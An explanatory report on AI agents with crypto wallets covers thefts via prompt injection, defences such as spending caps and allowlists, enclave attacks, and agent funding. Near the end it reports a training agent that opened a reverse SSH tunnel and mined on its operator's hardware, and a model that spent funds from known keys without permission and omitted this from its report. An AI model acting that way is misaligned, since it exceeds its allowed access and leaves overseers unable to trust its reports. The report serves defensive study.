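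Grok only decoded a message. The mistake was to let a chatbot's public posts authorise payments. Bankr's developer told users that an earlier version of the bot had ignored Grok's replies to prevent this, but a rewrite had dropped the block. The developer also said that the attacker had returned 80% of the funds. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes a statement in which Bankr stressed that it doesn't hold the wallet's keys and that whoever controls the X account controls the wallet. The attacker got the money without controlling the account, by influencing what it posted.

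AIXBT, a bot that comments on crypto markets, lost 55.5 ether (about $106,000) on 18 March 2025 in a theft that is harder to classify. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*, the attacker reportedly got into the bot's control panel at 2:00 a.m. UTC and queued two fraudulent prompts to transfer the money. The bot's maintainer, known as 0rxbt, said the loss was "not a result of agent manipulation". The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reports this statement but says the attacker had apparently also coaxed the bot with social media posts. OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025) attributes the loss to unauthorised access to the control panel, followed by malicious prompts.

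The control panel is the more likely point of entry. The database entry gives a specific time and number of prompts, and the maintainer, 0rxbt, responded by pausing the panel and changing servers and keys. But 0rxbt had a reason to defend the bot's reputation, and The Block found no detailed technical explanation on the day of the theft.

If this account is right, the attacker gave the bot orders through the owner's channel, like someone who steals a manager's login and tells an employee to pay a bill. Training the model to ignore outsiders would not have helped, but a limit on transfers would have if the attacker couldn't change it from the same panel.

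### Lobstar Wilde's mistake

In 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde sent tokens worth about $450,000 to a stranger on X when it was supposed to send a few hundred dollars' worth. Its developer had set it up on OpenClaw with an X account, access to trading and a wallet containing $50,000. Strangers then created a cryptocurrency named after it and sent the agent 5% of the supply. The agent regularly bought small amounts of this token and gave them to people who asked it for money.

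pashpashpash, in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, the developer's own account, traces the mistake to a software crash. One tool call had a name longer than the 200 characters that the model provider allowed. The provider then rejected every request that included the conversation, so the developer had to start a new one. OpenClaw normally prompts an agent to save important facts before it shortens a long conversation, but this step didn't run because of the crash.

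The agent still had its personality and notes on disk, and it reread its old conversations. It learned from them that it had a habit of giving tokens away, but not that it already owned about 52 million of them. When a stranger asked for 4 SOL (the currency of the Solana blockchain), then worth about $320, the agent bought roughly $300 worth of tokens. It checked its balance only after the purchase, mistook the full 52 million for what it had just bought, and sent them all. Subtracting the balance before the purchase from the balance afterwards would have given the number of tokens it had bought.

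Marino and Juels put the intended gift at $100, and the agent wrote $4 in its post on X, perhaps a mistake for 4 SOL. The developer's figure of about $300 is the best supported because it comes with a step-by-step account of the purchase.

The $450,000 is also the tokens' value at the quoted price, and the owner would have found it hard to sell them for anything close to that. According to SolanaFloor, the recipient sold them all within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000. There probably weren't enough buyers at the quoted price.

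Agents can also lose money on trades that contain no such mistake. Algithami points out that anyone can see a transaction before it enters a block. Other traders can buy first, which raises the price the agent pays, and then sell at a profit. An agent can limit this loss by stating the worst price it will accept.

### Which defence stops which failure?

Some defences protect the key, while others restrict what the agent can do with it. Restrictions also help against a thief who has the key, unless the key lets the thief bypass them.

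| Defence | Theft of the key | Trickery | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated signer | Keeps the key out of the agent's context and files | No protection | No protection |
| Key split among parties | One stolen share is not enough | Helps only if the parties check each payment separately | Helps only if the parties check each payment separately |
| Hardware keystore | The key stays in the device | No protection | No protection |
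| Smart account with a session key | Limits what a stolen session key can spend, but not what the owner's key can | Limits the loss | Limits the loss |
| Recipient allowlist | Helps only if the thief can't go around it | Blocks payments to strangers | Catches a wrong address, but not a wrong amount |
| Spending cap | Helps only if the thief can't go around it | Limits the loss | Limits the loss |
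| Human approval | Helps only if a payment can't happen without it | Stops payments that the person recognises as wrong | Stops payments that the person recognises as wrong |

#### Isolated signers

An isolated signer is a separate program or service that holds the key; the agent asks it for a payment and gets back a result. Kenney and colleagues tested a similar arrangement for passwords, a vault sold by their own company, Corvic AI. The agent names the service it wants to reach, and the vault adds the password after the request has left the agent's environment. The researchers ran 16 checks, including searching the agent's files and settings and sending requests to outside sites that repeat back what they receive. None of the checks found a password, and a request to the approved service worked.

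The researchers concluded that the vault was necessary but not sufficient. On their 25-point risk scale, it cut the risk of pasting a password into a prompt from 25 to 4, but the risk of prompt injection only to 12. These scores are their own judgements. Patlan and colleagues provide stronger evidence that isolating the keys is not enough. They got ElizaOS to send them real ether even though it already kept its keys away from the model.

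#### Keys split among parties

A split key's protection depends on the signing procedure. THORChain, a network for swapping coins between blockchains, found this out in May 2026, after a malicious participant joined the group that signed for its funds. Nominis (2026), citing THORChain's own investigation, reports that a flaw leaked a little key material each time the group signed. The attacker eventually rebuilt a complete key and took about $10.7 million, according to Halborn (2026).

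Splitting a key also doesn't protect against trickery if every party signs whatever the agent requests. It helps only if at least one party checks the payment against information the agent can't change.

#### Hardware keystores

A hardware keystore is a chip or device that creates a private key and never releases it. The computer sends the keystore data to sign and gets back a signature. Sambrook and Sovio connected keystores to agents that sign documents and code. They found that a keystore signs any request that arrives through a valid session, whether its operator intended the request or an attacker planted it in something the agent read.

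Their tests covered 144 attempted attacks, four runs of 12 scenarios on each of three models. In 108 of these attempts, the planted text told the agent to sign something that the operator hadn't asked for. With the keystore as the only protection, 18 of the 108 succeeded. The other 36 were the attempts to read out a key file, 8 of which had worked without a keystore. None worked with one, because there was no longer a file to read. Hardware therefore prevented the theft but not the trickery. (Most of the testing used software that imitates a keystore, although the researchers confirmed that their system also worked with a physical chip.)

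The researchers then added several checks in front of the keystore, and the overall success rate fell from 18.1% to zero. In the most important check, before the agent read anything from outside, the operator registered the hash (digital fingerprint) of the exact document to be signed. The system rejected every other document.

An owner could protect a regular bill in the same way, because the recipient and amount are known in advance. When an agent chooses its own purchases, there is no exact payment to compare against. For cases like this, Sambrook and Sovio's system asked a person. They also tried a second language model, which judged whether each request matched the operator's purpose. The second model caught a substitute document with an unrelated name, but approved one with a plausible name in all 60 trials.

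The study did not test payments, and its prototype doesn't support the elliptic curve that ordinary Bitcoin and Ethereum accounts use. The main finding should still apply to wallets, because a request to sign a payment doesn't show the device why the agent made it.

A keystore also needs to start from an unpredictable random number. In July 2026, attackers were exploiting weak recovery phrases that some COLDCARD hardware wallets for Bitcoin had generated. Bitcoin Optech (2026) told users to treat a phrase from an affected device as compromised unless they had added randomness by rolling dice.

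#### Smart accounts with limited session keys

A smart account, like the smart wallet that AgentKit offers, is a smart contract, so it can apply its owner's rules to each payment. It can accept several keys with different powers. A session key works only for certain actions, up to a set amount and until a set date. The agent uses the session key, and the owner keeps the main key where the agent can't reach it.

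This arrangement limits losses from theft as well as from trickery and error, because the blockchain itself enforces the rules. A thief who steals the session key can do only what the agent could have done, and the owner can cancel that key. The main key still needs protection, since anyone who holds it can change the rules. A fault in the contract's code could also let an attacker take everything.

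#### Recipient allowlists

An allowlist limits payments to addresses the owner has approved. It would have blocked the transfer from Grok's wallet and the redirected payments in Patlan and colleagues' tests, because the money went to unfamiliar addresses. According to CryptoSlate, Bankr already offered allowlists to users. Lobstar Wilde could not have used one because it gave money to strangers.

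The software that applies the list has to read the actual transaction, because a tricked agent may describe it wrongly. A transaction can also give another address permission to withdraw tokens later, without moving any money itself. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) proposes a signer that reads the recipient, amount and any such permission from the transaction itself. The signer refers any transaction it can't interpret to a person.

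Wang's design applies eight checks, including an allowlist, spending limits and a review of the first payment to any new recipient. Wang's target is to block at least 90% of unauthorised payments while stopping or delaying no more than 5% of legitimate ones. Wang presents this as a hypothesis and sets out how to test it. Wang assumes that the agent can reach the key only through these checks, and writes that the guarantee is void if an attacker can call the signing function directly.

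#### Spending caps

Suppose a wallet contains $20,000, the owner has set a cap of $50 a day, and ten days pass before anyone notices an attack. An attacker who has tricked the agent can take at most 10 × $50 = $500. A thief with the private key can bypass the software that enforces the cap and take the whole $20,000 in one transfer.

The loss from trickery can't exceed the daily cap multiplied by the number of days before discovery, or the balance if that is smaller. A cap that resets at midnight allows slightly more, because ten full days can include parts of eleven dates, so a $50 daily cap would limit the loss to $550. A cap on each payment without a daily total doesn't provide this protection, because the attacker can repeat the payment.

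The place where the owner sets the cap affects the result:

| Where the $50 cap applies | Most that a tricked agent can lose | Most that a thief with the agent's key can take |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the model's instructions | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| In separate software that guards an ordinary key | $500 | $20,000 |
| In a smart account that gives the agent a session key | $500 | $500 |

The simplest protection is to keep less money in the wallet. If it contains $500 and nobody adds more, no theft, trick or error can cost more than $500.

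Dollar caps are harder to apply to tokens with uncertain prices. Lobstar Wilde's gift was worth $450,000 at the quoted price but sold for about $40,000. Either figure would have exceeded a cap of a few hundred dollars. But software that relies on a quoted price could let a large payment through if an attacker can push that price down. A limit on the number of tokens avoids this problem.

#### Human approval

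A person who has to approve each payment can catch both trickery and error. Someone who knew that Lobstar Wilde was supposed to give away $300 would probably have questioned a transfer of 52 million tokens. But approving payments takes time and attention, and Sambrook and Sovio warn of approval fatigue, where people who receive too many requests stop examining them. Their experiments don't show how well people would judge these requests, because they counted an attack as blocked once the system referred it to a person.

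The person also has to see the real transaction. In February 2025, thieves stole $1.46 billion in ether from the exchange Bybit. According to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, a malicious update to the user interface had made the theft look like a legitimate transaction. An agent's owner faces the same risk when approving a payment based on the agent's summary. The owner can check that summary against a separate device that reads the recipient and amount from the transaction itself.

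## Can an agent hold a key that no person can reach?

Nobody has shown that an agent can hold a key that no person can reach. A secure enclave can keep a private key from someone who controls a server's software but has no physical access to the machine, and in 2024 a public experiment used one to lock an agent's makers out of its accounts. Researchers have since broken the enclaves in current server processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access, which an agent's operator often has.

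On an ordinary server, the operator can copy any key the agent uses, so the operator ultimately controls the agent's wallet. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* points out that a promise not to touch the key doesn't help, because outsiders can't check whether the operator keeps it. They also can't tell whether a payment came from the agent or from a person using its key. This matters to anyone who sends an agent money and wants to be sure that its developer won't take it.

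### How an enclave is meant to work

Hu and Fangting (2026) claim in *Agent Inheritance Protocol* that an enclave lets an agent create keys that nobody can extract, "its deployer included". The claim depends on the enclave's isolation and remote attestation.

Normally, an operating system can read the memory of the programs it runs. With isolation, the processor encrypts the enclave's memory and blocks other software, including the operating system, from reading it. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the versions now common on servers, protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). Enclaves and these protected virtual machines are both trusted execution environments, or TEEs.

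Remote attestation lets an outsider check which program is running in the enclave. For a wallet, it can work like this:

1. The operator starts the agent's program in an enclave, and the processor records a hash of the software.
2. The program picks a random private key and computes its address.
3. The program requests a signed report, called a quote, and puts the address in it. The quote also contains the software's hash and the version of the processor's firmware (its built-in software).
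4. An outsider checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker and that the hash matches the published code. The outsider then reads the code to make sure it never sends out the private key.
5. To make a payment, the program signs the transaction inside the enclave and releases only the signed result.

Coinbase also keeps customers' keys in enclaves, but the company can refuse signing requests. In this design, the program that decides on payments is in the enclave with the key.

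### The 2024 experiment

On 29 October 2024, team members from Nous Research, an AI company, and Flashbots, which develops software for Ethereum, launched an agent called TEE_HEE. It posted on X every 30 minutes and had its own Ethereum wallet. It ran in an Intel TDX virtual machine with no administrator login.

The wallet was easier to secure than the X account. The program generated the wallet's key inside the enclave and never sent it out, but the makers already knew the X account's password. The program replaced the passwords for the account and its linked email with random ones, and removed the phone number, connected apps and open sessions that could have let the makers back in. After making these changes, it requested an attestation quote containing the account's name, as evidence that the makers no longer had access.

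The X account stayed sealed for seven days. The program then printed the login credentials in a log so that the makers could recover the account or pass it to another agent. Nous Research doesn't mention releasing the Ethereum key or keeping a backup of it.

The makers could also switch the agent off at any time. They wrote that they could "simply pull the power plug" on the one machine that ran it. If they meant this literally, they probably also had physical access to the hardware, and later attacks showed that such access is enough to break this kind of seal.

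Outsiders could check much of the setup, but not all of it. Phala's *truth of AI Agent* explains the procedure for dstack, the company's software for running programs in enclaves, which TEE_HEE used. The enclave keeps a running hash that starts at zero. For each component, it computes:

new value = hash(old value, component's hash)

An outsider repeats the calculation with the published components and compares the result with the quote. Changing, dropping or reordering a component gives a different result.

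Phala acknowledged that people couldn't yet rebuild the base system exactly from its source code, so anyone checking it had to inspect the finished version. The makers also couldn't publish the agent's configuration file, because it contained secret API keys. Phala instead offered a zero-knowledge proof, which confirms a fact about hidden data without revealing the data. It proved that the file named the published program, without revealing the other settings.

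About 90 minutes after the launch, somebody created a token called $TEE, which soon had a nominal value of $45 million. Phala told readers that attestation made it easy to verify that the agent had no link to the token. Attestation can help show that the agent's program didn't create a token, but not what the agent's makers or anyone else did on another computer.

### What people still control

An operator who can't read the key can still stop the agent from using it by switching off the machine or cutting its network connection. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, call it a misconception that a wallet makes an agent autonomous, partly because its operator can shut down the servers. But a working enclave does prevent the operator from making payments, so they can't take the money as they could on an ordinary server.

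The developer also decides what the sealed program does. TEE_HEE gave up its X password after seven days because its makers had programmed it to. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes similar choices for agents that copy themselves. In one design, all the copies share a wallet set up by the developer, who can hinder them by withdrawing the money. In another, each copy has a private wallet and pays part of its surplus into a second wallet shared with the developer. Attestation can let outsiders discover such arrangements but doesn't prevent them.

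The model may also run outside the enclave. TEE_HEE sent its queries through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and its makers said they trusted OpenRouter to run them faithfully. A dishonest router or model company could have returned different text. If a model decides when to pay, whoever controls its replies can direct the money without seeing the key.

Developers can avoid this by running the model in an enclave too. Allen and colleagues report that Nvidia's enclave for graphics processors slows an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by less than 7% and barely slows larger models. This setup removes the outside model company, but the developer still chooses the model and its instructions. Strangers can also still trick the agent, as researchers did with ElizaOS.

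### Attacks on current enclaves

On 28 October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed an attack called TEE.fail. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that they extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines using equipment that cost less than $1,000. An earlier estimate for this type of equipment was about $170,000. An engineer at Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses enclaves, writes in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* that the attack takes about 15 minutes.

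An operator with a stolen attestation key could run an agent on an unprotected computer, copy the agent's private key and still show outsiders a valid quote. Chuang and colleagues broke the protection for every application that relies on dstack. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own. A year earlier, Phala had written that even hackers with physical access couldn't tamper with TEE_HEE.

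The researchers also took secrets directly from enclaves, including signing keys from a recent AMD processor. The keys were for ECDSA, the signature algorithm that ordinary Ethereum accounts use. The researchers didn't attack an agent's wallet, but the result makes it hard to argue that a wallet key would be safe from someone with the same access.

Intel and AMD both say that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that the research doesn't change this position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives it as the reason for planning no fix. Intel also told the researchers that it couldn't repair the memory encryption in existing processors with an update.

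These replies are reasonable for a bank that rents servers in a guarded data centre, but much less helpful for an agent that is supposed to keep a key from its own operator. If the operator owns the server, the enclave has to protect the key from the same attacker that Intel and AMD exclude.

Physical attacks have since become cheaper. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) forged attestation on Intel TDX with a small device that takes minutes to install. The device costs under $200, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. The attacker needs control of the server's software and brief physical access. The effect on AMD's enclaves is more limited. Intel and AMD again said that the attack was outside their threat models, the dangers their products are meant to resist.

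Some attacks don't require physical access. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed one that let a malicious cloud host read and change protected memory on AMD processors. It worked every time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD considered this one a vulnerability and released firmware updates.

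Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, found a deeper problem in AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors. Each chip repeatedly hashes a secret seed to produce a different signing key for each firmware version, with fewer rounds of hashing for newer versions. Because hashing can't feasibly be reversed, someone who breaks old firmware shouldn't be able to work out the key for a newer version. Shen and Qin extracted the seed itself, using only software, and could then forge reports for any version, which would make the machine look fully updated to an outsider.

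### Moving the machine out of the operator's reach

A developer can put the agent in someone else's data centre, where guards and locked rooms protect the hardware. But an ordinary quote doesn't show where the machine is. The Ritual engineer notes that someone could run Google's published firmware on a computer in a basement and get a TDX quote that looks like one from Google's data centre.

Some cloud companies add their own signature to confirm that the machine is theirs. Intel has designed a standard way for any hosting company to do this, but hadn't released the tools when *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* was published. In a project called Proof of Cloud, people check in person who controls a machine. Every blockchain network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already restricted who could run its enclaves or began to do so.

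An outsider must also be sure that they are connected to the machine that produced the quote. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that an attacker could redirect a connection from a genuine enclave to a compromised machine. They tested seven ways of tying the quote to the connection, and none prevented the attack, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). A payment to an address in a genuine quote would still reach that address, but private instructions meant for the agent might go to the compromised machine.

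Future enclaves could be stronger. *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, a post on Flashbots' forum, argues that the physical attacks reflect low demand for high-security hardware rather than a basic limit of the technology. Intel's history supports this. Its earlier enclaves for personal computers had stronger memory protection, which Intel gave up to increase protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. But a better design won't protect a key in a processor that is already in use, and the Ritual engineer expects hardware that can resist attacks by whoever holds it to take years.

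### If the enclave or the key is lost

If the only copy of a key is in an enclave's memory, cutting the power destroys the key, and the money can no longer be moved. Some programs save an encrypted copy that only the same code on the same processor can decrypt. This copy survives a restart, but it's useless if the processor fails and may be useless if the code changes.

Giving a person a recovery phrase would solve this problem, but that person could then spend the money. A smart account can instead accept a person's recovery key only after the agent has been inactive for a set time, such as 30 days.

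Keeping copies in several enclaves avoids relying on a person but gives a thief more places to attack. Suppose that each enclave has a 1% chance per year of leaking its contents to a thief and a 1% chance of failing permanently, and that these events are independent. These figures are only an illustration:

| Arrangement | Chance of theft in a year | Chance of losing the key in a year |
|---|---|---|
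| One enclave | 1% | 1% |
| A full copy in each of three enclaves | About 3% | 0.0001% |
| A key split among three enclaves, any two of which can sign | About 0.03% | About 0.03% |

The split key does best overall, but real enclaves are not independent. An attack that works on one processor probably works on others of the same model, and an operator who has all three machines could break into each.

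Conversely, a person can lose access while the agent keeps its key. In a speculative design paper, Hu and Fangting imagine an agent that goes on trading after its owner dies. It stops when it can't pay its costs, and anyone can revive it by sending money. They cite Spore.fun, a 2024 project whose agents have their own wallets, as evidence that this is close to reality. Their claim that nobody could shut such an agent down is too strong, because the agent would still need a computer and a model, and the supplier of either could cut it off.

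### Who can be kept away from the key?

The answer depends on the kind of access each person has:

| Person | Can an enclave keep the key from them? | What the protection depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A developer with only remote access | Yes, if the enclave works as designed, as in the TEE_HEE experiment | The chip maker, the published code and whoever has the machine |
| A cloud host's administrator with only software access | Sometimes, but attacks have succeeded on AMD processors | The chip maker's design and updates |
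| Anyone who can open the server | No, on the Intel and AMD processors that researchers have broken | Locks, guards and the honesty of the staff |
| The chip maker | Nobody outside the company can verify this | Trust in the company |

The chip maker's role is the hardest to remove, because a quote is only as reliable as the signature on it. Allen and colleagues point out that a manufacturer working with a spy agency could issue valid attestations for a fake enclave, and the design wouldn't prevent it. That wouldn't necessarily let the manufacturer or the agency read a key in an enclave that was already running. But an outsider who relied on the quote could send money to an agent whose key was never sealed.

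## Where does the money in an agent's wallet come from?

A new wallet is empty, so an agent's funds depend on whether anyone wants to send it money. Anyone who knows the address can pay into it, and the recipient doesn't have to agree or be online. The best-known agents with wallets got their money from their developers and from admirers on social media. Agents are also quickly getting better at work that people pay for. In two cases, a model in training took resources that nobody had given it.

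Even if an agent never shows identity documents, someone who held the money earlier often has. People who buy cryptocurrency with bank money usually buy it at an exchange, which has to know who they are. The exchange's records name the buyer, but not whoever receives the coins later.

### Money from the developer

In the simplest arrangement, a developer buys ether or a stablecoin at an exchange and withdraws it to the agent's address. The exchange's records then connect the agent to a named person. A developer who earned the coins instead may never have used an exchange, so there may be no such record.

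Even a small first deposit can be essential, because an agent with a fortune in donated tokens may be unable to sell any of them without a little ether for the network fee. Lobstar Wilde's developer gave it much more to start with, $50,000.

### The gift to Truth Terminal

In July 2024, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a bot that posted on X. A person managed the bot's wallet. The bot did not create the cryptocurrency, worth $225 million, that a popular story attributed to it a few months later.

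That person was Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand who experiments with language models, according to Helm in The Information. Ayrey started with Llama 70B, which anyone can download. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* explains that he trained it further through conversations with a modified version of Anthropic's Claude Opus. In June 2024, he gave the bot an X account, where it posted jokes, musings and a mock gospel about an obscene internet image.

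Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* dates Andreessen's first approach to 8 July, when he posted a demand to free the bot. The two then negotiated in public. The bot set out its plans, Andreessen called its terms acceptable and asked for a Bitcoin address, and the money arrived on 9 July. Ayrey maintained that the bot wrote its own posts, but according to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*, he also filtered them before they appeared, so a human screened the bot's side of the negotiation.

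On 10 October, somebody created a token named Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, on pump.fun, a website for launching tokens on the Solana blockchain. GOAT was a memecoin, a token whose price depends on attention rather than on a business behind it. Truth Terminal endorsed it, and traders rushed to buy. GOAT's total quoted value reached $225 million within a week and later passed $400 million. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* reports that Ayrey admitted neither he nor the bot had created the token.

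IQ.wiki values the bot's own holdings, which included 1.93 million GOAT, at more than $832,000 when the token's total value was over $400 million. The holdings were worth about 0.2% of that total. Strangers kept sending tokens to the wallet. Index.vn's *AI bot that posts unusual content receives $50,000 in bitcoin*, a secondhand account, puts the wallet's value at $40 million six months after Andreessen's gift.

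Ayrey controlled this money. In a post that IQ.wiki quotes, Ayrey wrote that the wallet "is managed by me" and would pass to a legal entity. Ayrey also decided what to sell. Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* reports that Ayrey privately sold the bot's holdings in another memecoin on the condition that the tokens be "held responsibly". Ayrey could change the bot's code or shut it down at any time.

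According to Protos, Andreessen knew he was really giving the money to Ayrey, and both men were playing along with the joke. Helm also describes the gift as an apparent attempt to fund Ayrey's project. Truth Terminal's posts did attract the donor and then the traders, but it never had sole control of a fortune, so it is poor evidence that an AI system can own one.

The transfer involved no identity check on the recipient, though Andreessen and Ayrey were both publicly known. Protos argues that Ayrey, as the owner, had legal duties, including some that covered promoting securities and dealing with sanctioned parties. The traders who bought GOAT could use pseudonymous addresses. If the bot alone had held the key, perhaps in an enclave, the network would still have delivered the gifts.

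Lobstar Wilde's tokens were also a gift from strangers. A new token costs very little to create, so an agent's admirers can easily make it rich on paper this way.

### Why donated tokens sell for less than their quoted value

Many tokens trade through a pool, a smart contract that holds reserves of two currencies and exchanges one for the other. A common design sets the price by keeping the product of the two reserves constant. If a pool holds 1 million tokens and $100,000 in stablecoins, the quoted price is 10 cents per token. At that price, an agent's 9 million tokens appear to be worth $900,000.

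Suppose a trading pool holds 1 million tokens and $100,000, and an agent holds another 9 million tokens with a quoted value of $900,000. The pool sets prices so that the number of tokens multiplied by the number of dollars stays constant. If the agent sells all its tokens, the pool will hold 10 million tokens and $10,000. The agent therefore gets $90,000 before fees, a tenth of the quoted value. The stranger who sold Lobstar Wilde's tokens got a similar fraction of their quoted value. The $40 million estimate for Truth Terminal's wallet also overstates what a sale would have raised, but nobody can say by how much without knowing how many buyers each token had.

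### Trading and selling to other programs

Trading can't fill an empty wallet, because the agent needs something to trade. Once it has a balance, it can use a pool like the one above without opening an account or identifying itself. On an ordinary exchange, it trades through the account of a customer whom the exchange has identified. Either way, it can lose the money it started with.

An agent can also earn money by selling data or a small service to other programs. It publishes a price and an address, and the buyer's program sends a stablecoin payment, for example through the x402 protocol. Neither program has to give the other a name. An exchange may have identified the person who first bought the stablecoins, but that person is on the buyer's side. The selling agent needs a computer that stays online, so a hosting company may know who pays for that computer.

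### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, is the best measure of whether agents could earn a living from ordinary customers. When the test was published, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard (Mazeika et al., 2025). The best score is now 41.3%.

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, which supplies data for training models, developed the test together. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, they gathered 550 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for individual jobs. They kept 240, including architectural drawings, animated advertisements, sound effects, data analysis and web applications. The median project had paid $200 and taken a professional 11.5 hours.

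The agent receives the client's brief and any accompanying files, and must deliver finished work. Three human evaluators compare it with the professional's work and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equally good. The score is the percentage of projects that pass.

| Date | Best agent | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|---|
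| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the 15.8% result, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports the latest one. An agent given 100 such projects and paid only for acceptable work would have earned two or three fees in late 2025 and would earn about 41 now. In Anthropic's comparison, other models scored much lower, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%.

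Longer jobs don't seem to be harder for agents on this test. In the mid-2026 results, success rates stayed level or rose slightly for jobs that had taken a professional longer. So an agent looking for income wouldn't have to stick to tiny tasks. It could also choose the kinds of work it does best, which the test doesn't allow. Early successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and data retrieval.

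The score still overstates how easily an agent could earn money by itself, because the test leaves out jobs that require talking to the client, and the agent doesn't have to find customers, agree a price or collect the fee. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, warns against reading the 41.3% as a share of the world's jobs. Models have also done less well on other kinds of work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

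An agent working alone must also judge whether its work is good enough to send. The Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own results, and that adding a second agent to criticise each draft improved the work. But when it built an AI judge to replace the human evaluators, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had supplied an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom from an image generator, alongside a 3D model that a judge had to open to see was malformed.

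Freelancers get most of this work through companies that know who they are. The projects in the index came from verified Upwork freelancers, so an agent would probably need to borrow a person's account to get the same jobs. A client who found the agent directly could send stablecoins to its address without anyone checking a name. The index doesn't measure how many clients would do that, or whether the fees would cover an agent's costs.

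### The ROME mining incident

Mining can produce money without a customer or a donor. On networks like Bitcoin, whoever adds a block receives newly created coins at an address of their choice. These coins have no previous owner whom an exchange could have identified. But mining requires hardware and electricity, and someone normally has to pay for both.

Researchers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba report in *Let It Flow* (2025) that an agent they were training used their hardware to mine cryptocurrency. They were teaching the agent, ROME, to carry out programming tasks using reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. ROME could run code on Alibaba's cloud servers inside a sandbox, an environment meant to keep its actions from affecting other systems.

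The cloud service's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach machines on the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs.

The researchers then compared the times of the firewall's alerts with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The model's logs showed that it had started the steps that led to the traffic. In one episode it opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside a protected network that lets an outside computer send commands in. The researchers also found that it had diverted graphics processors from training to mining.

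The agent's tasks didn't include opening a tunnel or mining, and it didn't need to do either to complete them. The matching times and logs are good evidence that the activity came from the agent's own sessions, not an unrelated break-in. The activity also recurred across runs, so a single accident is unlikely.

There is much less evidence about what the agent was trying to do. The researchers call the mining an "instrumental side effect" of training, but they don't show how it could have improved the agent's score. They describe the logs without quoting the commands, so readers can't tell whether the agent deliberately wrote or chose mining software, or ran a downloaded package that contained it. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* suggests that the training data may have included material about mining, but acknowledges that the trigger is unclear.

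Live Science also reports that the behaviour didn't appear during training. This seems to be a misreading, since the researchers traced the alerts to the agent's training runs. They may have meant only that their first warning came from the firewall rather than from their training graphs.

The researchers do not say where any proceeds went, which is the biggest gap for the question of funding. They name no coin, amount or receiving address. The agent might have mined to an address whose key it had generated, to one it copied from an example, or to one belonging to whoever wrote the software. It may not have earned anything. The incident shows that an agent in training used someone else's hardware for work that can produce money, but it does not show that the agent had money of its own.

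### The OpenAI test-wallet incident

In a clearer case, on 26 June 2026, a model at OpenAI spent tokens from a wallet that nobody had given it. The model, a member of the GPT-5.6 Sol family in internal training, had the task of updating a prototype for trading cryptocurrency and deploying its smart contracts on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum. The tokens it spent were test-network tokens with no market value.

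Sepolia charges fees as Ethereum does, but in its own test ether, which developers normally get free from websites called faucets. According to Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*, OpenAI had not given the model a funded wallet or permission to spend from any account it might find. The model tried the faucets but got no tokens.

The model then tried recovery phrases that are publicly known among developers. It wrote a script that checked 362 addresses derived from them, and found one with enough test ether. The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent* reports that the model signed the transaction with that account's private key. The network charged the account a fee for installing the contracts. The model didn't move the remaining tokens to another wallet.

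The model's recorded reasoning includes a brief question about whether using known keys and funds was ethical. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* quotes the answer, which called the funds "effectively abandoned" and Sepolia "valueless". The model then used the keys and funds, and its final report on the task didn't mention finding the account or spending from it.

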